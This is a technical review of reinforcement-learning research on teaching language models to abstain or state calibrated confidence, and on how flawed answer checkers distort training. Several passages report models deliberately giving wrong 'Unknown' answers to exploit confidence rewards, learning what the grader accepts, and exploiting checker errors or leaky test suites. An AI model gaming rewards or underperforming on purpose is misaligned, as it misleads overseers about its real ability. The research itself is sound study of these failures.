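Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same point about tests in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare language models to students who guess on hard exam questions, and argue that plausible falsehoods persist because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. They want developers to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the leaderboards that reward guessing. In their 2026 *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes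 hallucinations*, they again blame accuracy-based evaluation, along with next-word prediction in pre-training.

### The break-even probability

Now let a correct answer score +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) on average and abstaining is worth 0, so answering pays only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Penalty λ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
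| Answer only if p exceeds | 0% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 91% | 95% |

Here p is the chance that the answer the model is about to give is right. This can differ from the solve rate because by then the model can draw on its own working. Some studies fix the penalty at −1 and vary the score a for abstaining, which makes the threshold (1 + a)/2.

Stating the scoring rules in the prompt is not enough to make models abstain, according to *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025). The researchers told eleven leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even where always abstaining would have scored higher. Newer models have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, two of the models tested, so current models may behave differently.

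### Three-way rewards on factual questions

The most direct comparison of ±1 and three-way rewards is in *TruthRL*, by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026). They trained two models with GRPO to answer factual questions, once with ±1 scores and once with +1, 0 and −1. The table averages results from four benchmarks on which the models had to answer from memory.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
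|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, untrained | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| ±1 reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| ±1 reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The ±1 reward almost eliminated abstention. It made both models more accurate but raised the share of wrong answers by about 10 points, because the models now guessed at questions they used to decline. After training with the three-way reward, the Llama model was right on about 60% of the questions it answered, up from 38% before training. The pattern was similar when the models could consult retrieved documents, except that the ±1 reward slightly lowered the Llama model's error rate.

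Wei and colleagues' main measure, truthfulness, is accuracy minus the error rate. This equals the average three-way reward, so a model trained on that reward should score well. The separate rates in the table are more informative, and they show that the trained Qwen model was about 4 points less accurate than the untrained one.

Results on medical multiple-choice questions were less uniform. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) scored wrong answers −1 and varied the score for abstaining. When abstaining scored 0, a 2-billion-parameter Granite model abstained on 78% of questions and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16%. When abstaining scored 0.3, Granite abstained on every question and Qwen on 41%. Before training, Granite got just under half of the questions right and Qwen about two thirds, so with abstaining scored at 0, Granite was on average below the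 50% threshold for answering and Qwen was above it.

### Three-way rewards on logic puzzles and maths

Mohamadi and colleagues call their version of the three-way reward Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried it on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver uses each person's statements to work out who is lying. They used Dr. GRPO to train a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B for each value of λ.

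With λ = 0, the model hardly ever abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With λ between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

Training seems to have failed in that last run, at λ = 20, although Mohamadi and colleagues present the result as the cautious end of a progression. In their own cross-check, the model trained at λ = 10 averages 0.559 when scored with a penalty of 20, while a model that always abstains gets 0. The λ = 20 run therefore missed a much better policy.

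The λ = 1 model could often solve these puzzles on another attempt after first answering "I don't know". When the researchers asked it again after each abstention, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

For maths, they trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, after a short warm-up to teach the answer format. The last two columns show the result of applying the scoring rule to the published rates.

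| Trained with | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| λ = 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 6.2% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| λ = 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

A penalty of 1 seems worthwhile here, since it removed nearly half of the errors and lowered accuracy by one point. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy by another 25 points and avoided 3.5 points of errors, which is close to the trade-off the reward rule implies. If the two models differ only in the additional problems they decline, about 88% of those answers would have been right, just below the 91% chance of being right needed to make answering worthwhile at λ = 10.

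Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model to take the penalty λ from its prompt, which would be more convenient than training one model per penalty. The model responded only weakly to the stated penalty and did not match the separately trained models.

Jha and colleagues' experiment on MATH went less well. Before training, their Granite model chose its "I don't know" option on only 0.03% of problems. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight rollouts contains an abstention, so GRPO almost never has one to compare with an answer. After reinforcement learning with a score of −0.25 for abstaining, the model never abstained, and got 66% of problems right and 34% wrong.

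To make abstention more common, Jha and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% of questions right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They compare it with the untrained model and report that errors halved while accuracy fell by about 10 points. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, though, accuracy was 31 points lower and errors were 8 points lower.

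They also tried replacing only the answers the untrained model had got wrong, then varied the score for abstaining.

| Score for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 2.5% | 25.2% | 69.4% | 5.4% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 21.3% | 33.7% | 44.4% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 81.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 96.1% |

When "I don't know" scored 0, as in the usual three-way reward, the model gave up on nearly every problem, although the same base model could reach 66% accuracy with ordinary training. Only half of the few answers it still gave were right. The test set had only about 100 problems, so small differences in these results mean little, but sampling error can't explain a rise from 5% to 96%.

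### Why abstention can take over

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure the abstention trap and traces it to how GRPO compares rollouts. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions score highest and always get a positive advantage. The table shows examples for groups of eight rollouts.

| Group | λ | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
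| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | 1 | — | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | 20 | — | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 6 wrong, 1 abstention, 1 correct | 1 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | any | — | +0.38 | −2.65 |

When a group has only two kinds of outcome, the size of λ makes no difference, for the same reason that −1 and 0 are interchangeable in ordinary GRPO. As the third row shows, abstaining at λ = 1 gets a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, so Wei and colleagues are wrong to say in *TruthRL* that abstention is penalised in any group with a correct answer.

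The threshold is meant to make a model abstain on problems it usually gets wrong. But early in training, these may include problems it could learn to solve. If it stops attempting them, it gets no correct rollouts to learn from. Once the model abstains in every rollout in a group, the rewards are all equal and every advantage is zero.

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on factual questions from Natural Questions and found that the three-way reward lowered accuracy early in training at every batch size they tried. At the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question.

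Their remedy, KARL, scores abstaining +1 if no rollout in the group is correct and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any is. The first stage of training applies this rule to half of the questions and the 0/1 reward to the rest, so that the model keeps trying to answer. The second stage applies the rule to every question.

| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-7B: wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: abstained |
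|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| 0/1 reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

KARL answered more questions correctly than the three-way reward, but also made more errors. Gao and colleagues say that KARL maintains accuracy, which is true relative to the untrained models, but the 0/1 reward was 11 to 14 points more accurate than KARL. KARL scored higher than the three-way reward on correct minus wrong answers in seven of their eight comparisons across four sets of factual questions. The exception was the Qwen model in the table, where KARL scored 2.1 and the three-way reward 6.8.

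The first stage needs both kinds of reward. The Llama model stopped abstaining when that stage used only the 0/1 reward, and the second stage could not restore the behaviour because no rollout contained an abstention. Accuracy fell to 36.0% when training used the group-dependent rule from the start.

KARL also sets the penalty for an error implicitly, through the group size. If the other seven rollouts in a group of eight all attempt the problem, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when p is below about 20%. In a group of sixteen, the figure is about 13%. Users can't directly set a threshold of, say, 90%. The threshold also rises as more rollouts abstain, because correct answers then appear in fewer groups, so the rule can still reinforce a drift towards abstaining.

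None of this training used maths problems, but Gao and colleagues tested the finished Llama models on GSM8K. The three-way model abstained on 3.0% of problems and the KARL model on 1.3%, and both had an accuracy of about 86%.

### A collapse that looks like progress

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that abstention can also take over without GRPO's normalisation, and that a KL penalty may fail to stop it. Let a be the probability that the model attempts a question, and v the logit that controls it. The reward and the KL penalty then push v by

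$$\text{reward: } a(1-a)\big[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda\big] \qquad\qquad \text{KL penalty: } -\beta\,a(1-a)(v - v_0)$$

where v₀ is the starting value and β the strength of the penalty. Both contain the factor a(1 − a). This is 0.25 when the model attempts half of the questions, but only about 0.001 when it attempts one in a thousand. As the model falls silent, the force that should pull it back fades along with the reward signal.

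If every question had its own logit, the model would still learn roughly the right decision for each. A collapse requires that questions share parameters and that answering all of them loses points on average. For example, let λ = 4.5, and suppose the model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Answering earns an average of 0.45 on the first half and −3.4 on the second, or about −1.5 overall. A shared tendency to answer therefore falls, and the model becomes less likely to answer even the questions where answering earns points. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from about −1.5 towards 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

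GRPO adds another distortion when answers are rare. If one rollout in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, its advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. This makes the effective penalty 1 and the confidence threshold 50%. A trainer who set λ = 20 to demand 95% confidence would therefore be encouraging answers at 60% confidence. DAPO's dynamic sampling doesn't help, because discarding the all-abstain groups leaves the average push per rollout unchanged.

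Che and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose first token had to be either a decision to answer or a refusal. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of attempting them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97% right, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions and the median stayed at 1.000, which shows that penalties on hard questions had made the model refuse easy ones.

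A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. It gave almost no answers for about 6,000 steps, longer than most trainers would wait, before it began answering again.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. Che and colleagues built their question sets so that answering everything would lose points, and their models had to choose whether to answer before doing any reasoning. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the problem because it used λ = 1 and perhaps easier training data. But both models that Wei and colleagues trained with TruthRL got fewer than half of the test questions right before training, with or without retrieval, so answering everything would have lost points there too unless the training questions were much easier.

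The condition helps to explain the maths results. Qwen3.5-4B could get 88.6% of its MATH problems right, so answering everything had a positive expected reward for any λ below about 7.8, and Mohamadi and colleagues saw no collapse. Jha and colleagues' Granite model started at just under 50% accuracy, slightly below the break-even point for a three-way reward with λ = 1, and after fine-tuning it abstained on 96% of problems. This agreement is suggestive, but neither group tested the mechanism directly.

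### Training a stated confidence

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and whoever deploys it discards answers whose confidence falls below a chosen threshold. They trained the model with separate rewards for correctness and accurate confidence. On their 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They used a small added layer to read the confidence from the network's internal state, so the result does not show that a model can learn to state its confidence in words.

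Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained models to do that. In their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), the model ends its reasoning with an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. If r is the 0/1 score, the reward is

$$r - (c - r)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Averaging over right and wrong outcomes gives an expected reward of

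$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only if the model states its true chance of success, and the first term grows with that chance, so the model gets the highest expected reward by giving its best available answer and stating its confidence honestly. The Brier score alone would not achieve this. If the model's chance of success were p = 0.3, an honest attempt would score −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would score 0.

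Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on maths problems and on HotpotQA, which asks factual questions about supplied paragraphs. The maths results are averages over three benchmarks. Calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. Separation is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Maths | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
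|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 0/1 reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| 0/1 reward plus a separate confidence model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| RLCR after supervised warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 0.78 |

RLCR kept nearly all of the accuracy and greatly reduced the calibration error. But for deciding when to abstain, it matters more how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that reported 73% confidence on every problem would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out its mistakes. Plain RLCR was worse at this separation than a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right, and matched it only after supervised warm-up on examples of uncertainty analysis. With the warm-up, accuracy on other kinds of questions fell from 47.8% before training to 43.8% after.

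On HotpotQA, RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for the 0/1 reward. Asking the 0/1 model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its calibration error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward.

Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning, with its 0/1 reward, hurts calibration, but their figures support this only for unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, calibration error rose from 0.45 to 0.49 after maths training and from 0.40 to 0.46 after HotpotQA training. On the tasks the models trained on, the error fell but remained large.

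RLCR may train models less effectively on hard problems. If a model reports its confidence honestly, a solve rate of p earns an expected reward of p² instead of p, so raising the solve rate from 1% to 2% adds only 0.0003 instead of 0.01. Che and colleagues recommend giving correctness more weight than RLCR's equal weighting, so that improvement is always rewarded. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their three-way reward with an RLCR-style model on MATH. The two scored equally when errors carried no penalty, and the three-way reward scored higher when they did. Training a model directly to abstain can therefore work well in maths when the model is strong enough to avoid a collapse.

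### Confidence rewards that pay for wrong answers

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that RLCR and the three-way reward are closely related. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule sets the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), so answering breaks even when the probability of being correct is t. A model that states confidence c can be treated as answering at every threshold below c and abstaining at every threshold above it. Averaging its scores over all thresholds with weight 2(1 − t) gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, which equals RLCR's reward.

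Other confidence rewards can encourage a model to fail on purpose. If a trainer doubles the Brier term, an honest attempt with probability p of being correct scores p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below 0.5, so the model scores higher by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding log loss, another standard measure of confidence, to the correctness reward has the same effect when p is below about 0.65.

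Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two maths datasets, DeepMath-103K and BigMath, and measured accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | DeepMath: easy | Medium | Hard | BigMath: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% | 95.4% | 75.5% | 32.3% |
| RLCR's reward | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% | 95.3% | 74.8% | 31.2% |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier term | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 75.2% | 31.9% |
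| Correctness plus log loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 69.8% | 27.5% |
| Equal weight on every threshold | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% | 95.1% | 74.6% | 31.7% |

On DeepMath, two rewards that look reasonable reduced accuracy to almost zero. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which amounts to abstaining. Using the Brier score or log loss without a correctness reward had the same result on both datasets.

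The formula for the doubled Brier term predicts that the model will also fail deliberately on BigMath's hard problems, since it solves only a third of them, but accuracy there barely changed. This may be because most BigMath problems are easy enough that honest attempts earn more reward on average than deliberate failure, while DeepMath's are not. This would resemble Che and colleagues' collapse, in which the average over all questions determines what the model does on each.

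Tan and colleagues prove that the rewards in the second and last rows give no incentive to fail, and they describe accuracy under such rewards as largely similar to accuracy under correctness-only training. That description fits RLCR, which lost about 2 points on DeepMath, but not the reward in the last row, which lost 13 to 20. Equal weighting emphasizes high thresholds more, where confident mistakes are penalized very heavily, and this may have made training harder even though the incentives were sound.

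On factual questions, accuracy fell more selectively. When the researchers removed some of the supporting paragraphs from HotpotQA, the doubled Brier term lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easiest questions and from 21% to 10% on the hardest.

All of these methods treat the grader's verdict as correct. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can carry over into the confidence estimates, because a model trained this way learns how likely the grader is to accept its answer, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be right.

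## Answer checkers that make mistakes

A checker can reject a right answer (a false negative), which then scores −1, or accept a wrong one (a false positive), which then scores +1. The damage to training depends on how often each mistake happens and whether the mistakes are random or follow a pattern.

### Where each step goes wrong

A rule-based checker extracts the answer from a solution, normalises its notation and compares it with a reference answer. In one problem from MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems from MATH, each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four do. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, report that a model answered 0.028672. The reference answer was 448/15625, exactly the same number, but a checker that looked for a matching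 fraction rejected the decimal.

A checker can fail to extract an answer before it compares anything. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four open-source checkers, which accepted between 0% and 75.1% of right answers that were still inside their answer box. The rejections are partly by design, because some checkers expect another program to remove the box, but a trainer who doesn't know this will penalise right answers. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cites a case in which changing only the extraction method moved MATH scores by up to 10 points.

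Punctuation can cause normalisation to fail. Xin found that Math-Verify, the library Falcon-H1R uses for its second check, sometimes accepted an expression but rejected the same expression with a full stop after it.

Comparing numerical values would mark the island answer correct, but it needs a tolerance, which can be too loose. One of Xin's checkers treats numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one error on answers of 10,000 or more. AIME answers stop at 999, so they are safe from this error, but other integer datasets may not be. The same checker crashed or timed out on 12.7% of the equivalent pairs that Xin gave it. If a trainer counts a crash as a failure, as DAPO's "every other case" would, a right answer again scores −1.

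The reference answer can itself be wrong. The checker then makes both kinds of error, rejecting every correct solution and rewarding any that repeats the mistake. *Checking the Checkers* covers work by Zhu and Kang (2026), who collected answers that a model had supposedly got wrong and found that 16.4% were correct. These had been marked wrong because either the reference was incomplete or the comparison had failed.

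A language-model checker replaces some or all of these steps with a judgement. It can recognise unfamiliar notation but can also accept nonsense. In another of Cai and colleagues' examples, a model miscopied a sum and then wrote a long string of empty answer boxes, and the checker marked the response correct.

### How often checkers err

Xin measured false negatives without having anyone grade answers. Xin rewrote each reference answer in a way that could not change its meaning, then used the checker to compare the two versions, so every rejection was a false negative. Xin used 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, to cover rare forms such as sets and intervals.

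| Checker | Rewrites accepted | Accepted, without synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math's text normaliser | 95.2% | 87.8% |
| Text, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 84.1% |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 57.5% |

The two Math-Verify settings disagreed on half of the pairs, so the library's name alone is not enough to identify the checker. The 41-point range is only approximate. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but scored each checker only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle, so the number of pairs varied from 22,953 to 31,266. Removing the synthetic answers also narrows the range to 31 points and reverses the order of the top two checkers.

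Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the default setting's failures, largely because the test had about 25 times as many rewrites of this kind as rewrites of sets and intervals. The checker failed on 37% of each kind, but the punctuation failures are easier to fix.

For errors on real solutions, Cai and colleagues checked 500 answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning.

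| Checker | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 52 (10.4%) | 0 (0%) |
| Language model | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

These percentages are shares of all 500 answers. If 52% of the answers were right, the accuracy Cai and colleagues report for this model elsewhere, then the rule-based checker rejected 20% of the right answers, while the language-model checker rejected 31% of them and accepted 70% of the wrong ones. The rule-based figure may be too high, because their example of a false negative fails only under exact matching, and the checker they describe for training also compares numerical values.

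*Checking the Checkers* reports that a larger audit, Xu and colleagues' *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were correct. The checker had rejected these correct answers mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Cai and colleagues call the figure a false negative rate in one place, but it is a share of the rejected answers, whereas a false negative rate is a share of the right answers. If the checker had also accepted 226,000 answers, all of them right, its false negative rate would have been 28%. The survey reports that, in mathematics, rule-based checkers typically accept 86% to 93% of right answers, and that at least 99% of the answers they accept are right.

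Language-model checkers more often accept wrong answers than reject right ones, though some are strict. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared checkers on about 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. Models trained specifically as checkers were the most accurate but missed valid answers in unfamiliar forms. General models recognised more of those forms but were more likely to accept wrong answers. One leading specialised checker got 96.5% of its verdicts right in chemistry and 89.1% overall. Since each subject has about 1,000 questions, its accuracy in mathematics works out at about 79%.

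### What random errors do to the update

Suppose the checker accepts each wrong answer with probability a and rejects each right one with probability b, regardless of what else the solution contains. On the ±1 scale, a right answer then scores (1 − b) − b = 1 − 2b on average, and a wrong one scores a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. If R is the true reward, +1 or −1, and R̃ is the score the checker gives, one formula covers both cases:

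$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R \mid R] = (a-b) + (1-a-b)\,R$$

Cai and colleagues use a = 10% and b = 20% in their main simulations. At these rates, a right answer receives an average reward of +0.6 and a wrong one −0.8.

The first term is the same for every solution, so subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − a − b. When J is positive, random errors make the average update smaller but don't change its direction. When J is zero, the average update is zero, and when J is negative, training reinforces wrong answers.

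Individual updates can still be badly wrong. If all eight rollouts in a group are right and the checker rejects one, GRPO gives that correct solution an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38. Without the mistake, the group would have had no effect. At b = 20%, the checker rejects at least one correct solution in 83% of groups on a problem the model always solves. At a = 10%, it accepts at least one wrong answer in 57% of groups on a problem the model never solves. These updates cancel over many groups, but they add noise to training.

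GRPO's division by the standard deviation shrinks the average update further, because the standard deviation depends on the share of rollouts the checker accepts. That share is a + Jp, where p is the true solve rate. With large groups and the same error rates, the average update is 68% of its error-free length at p = 0.25, but 23% at p = 0.01 and 17% at p = 0.99. Random errors therefore reduce learning most on the hardest and easiest problems.

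When the checker marks a correct solution wrong and training uses no baseline, the 0/1 reward produces no update from that solution, while the ±1 reward pushes the model away from it. Positive-only and negative-only training differ in the same way.

The constant a − b also matters when a model can abstain for a score of 0, because the checker's errors don't affect that score. With a = 0 and b = 20%, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the model's probability of being right is above 62.5%, compared with 50% for an error-free checker. Training with a strict checker therefore encourages the model to abstain more often.

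### Training on deliberately corrupted rewards

*Checking the Checkers* summarises an experiment in which Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, so that every right answer to those questions counted as wrong and every wrong answer as right. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. When they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, which makes J zero, the model did not learn.

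On each reversed question, the average update favours wrong answers. Training still succeeds because all the questions share one network, and what the model learns from the other 60% outweighs the damage. Much of what it learns may be how to format its answers, which a model can pick up from a weak signal. The starting score of 4.82% is suspiciously low, given that the related Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52% in Cai and colleagues' tests before any reinforcement learning.

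Llama-3.1-8B was much less robust, and collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions. J is 0.4 in that case, so the formula predicts slower learning, not collapse. The formula describes the average update and leaves out noise, clipping and the model's starting abilities.

Errors on individual rollouts do more harm than errors on whole groups. The survey describes programming experiments by Plesner and colleagues (2026) in which reversing the rewards for up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing them for only 10% of individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because of groups in which every rollout gets the same score. If every rollout in a group is wrong, reversing the whole group still gives them all the same score and produces no update, but reversing one rollout gives that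 wrong answer a large positive advantage.

The type of error matters too. On programming tasks, Rad and colleagues (2026) compared two corrupted rewards with the same J of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. GRPO's normalisation could produce a gap in this direction. On a problem with a 10% solve rate, the average update is 1.44 times as long with a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 60% as with those rates swapped.

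Random errors can also lower a model's final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) report losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model, after a fixed amount of training with a KL penalty and no clipping. The KL penalty makes a permanent loss more likely, because random errors shrink the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers while the penalty stays the same. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training setup probably explains part of the loss.

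Cai and colleagues also found damage outside mathematics. After they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a = 10% and b = 20%, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. Training with clean rewards left it at 73.9%. The formula does not predict such a large drop when J is 0.7.

Real checkers rarely make independent random errors. A checker that can't parse decimals rejects them every time, and a wrong reference answer affects every attempt at its problem. Zhang (2026) makes the same point about code in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*: a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program on every attempt, so the errors don't average out. Errors that a model learns to trigger can do far more damage than random ones.

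Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the references and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them.

### Rechecking and correcting the rewards

The simplest remedy for false negatives is to recheck rejected answers. Xu and colleagues did this with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this raised average accuracy from 51.82% to 54.46% and made each training step take 6% longer. Other improved checkers brought gains of 0.8 to 2.3 points, and the 2.3-point gain required 25.7% more training time.

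Cai and colleagues also used TinyV but rechecked only about a tenth of the rejected answers. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model checker | Rule-based, with rechecking | Rechecking plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
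| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The language-model checker gave worse results than the rule-based checker on all four models, and Llama scored lower after training with it than before. This fits the audit, whose counts imply that J was at most about 0.04, regardless of how many answers were correct. Rechecking alone helped only one model. On the smallest Qwen model, TinyV overturned 23% of the rejections it reviewed, and some of the answers it accepted may have been wrong.

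Their own contribution is a pair of corrections for known error rates. If r is the checker's 0/1 score, the backward correction replaces it with

$$\frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

which equals the true score on average. The forward correction multiplies the gradient of an accepted solution by b and that of a rejected one by b − 1, so it needs only the false negative rate. The trainer can estimate that rate from the rechecked answers.

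Both corrections only shift and rescale the score. Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalisation would cancel them, just as it cancels the difference between 0 and −1, so they skip that step. They use the mean of the other rollouts as the baseline for the backward correction and no baseline for the forward one.

Even without the normalisation, the corrections add little, because the uncorrected reward already gives an average update in the right direction if errors are random. With its baseline, the backward correction is RLOO with a larger step. The forward correction is REINFORCE with a constant baseline of 1 − b, which doesn't change the average update when the rollouts are fresh. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this about the forward correction, but argue that the constant still matters with finite batches, clipping and a KL penalty.

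The forward correction also closely resembles the penalty-heavy training covered earlier. At b = 20%, accepted solutions get a weight of +0.2 and rejected ones −0.8. At b = 0, the rule becomes negative-only training. The correction's gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based reward could therefore come from heavier penalties or from dropping GRPO's normalisation, rather than from correcting the checker's errors. In a robustness test, accuracy hardly changed when the assumed false negative rate varied around the true value of 20%, as this explanation predicts. Running the same weights with an error-free checker would help separate the two explanations.

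The corrections had a much larger effect when the checker's errors depended on the answer's format. In a simulation where a was 20% and b was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, ordinary GRPO lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

These corrections don't solve the problem of wrong references. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on their replaced answers even when they supplied the true error rates, and only rechecking the references helped. More generally, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training usually isn't enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong, so finding them takes separate audits of correctness.

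### Random rewards that still improved Qwen

When a + b = 1, as with a coin toss (a = b = 50%), J is zero and the score contains no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* recounts that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after the Qwen model's release.

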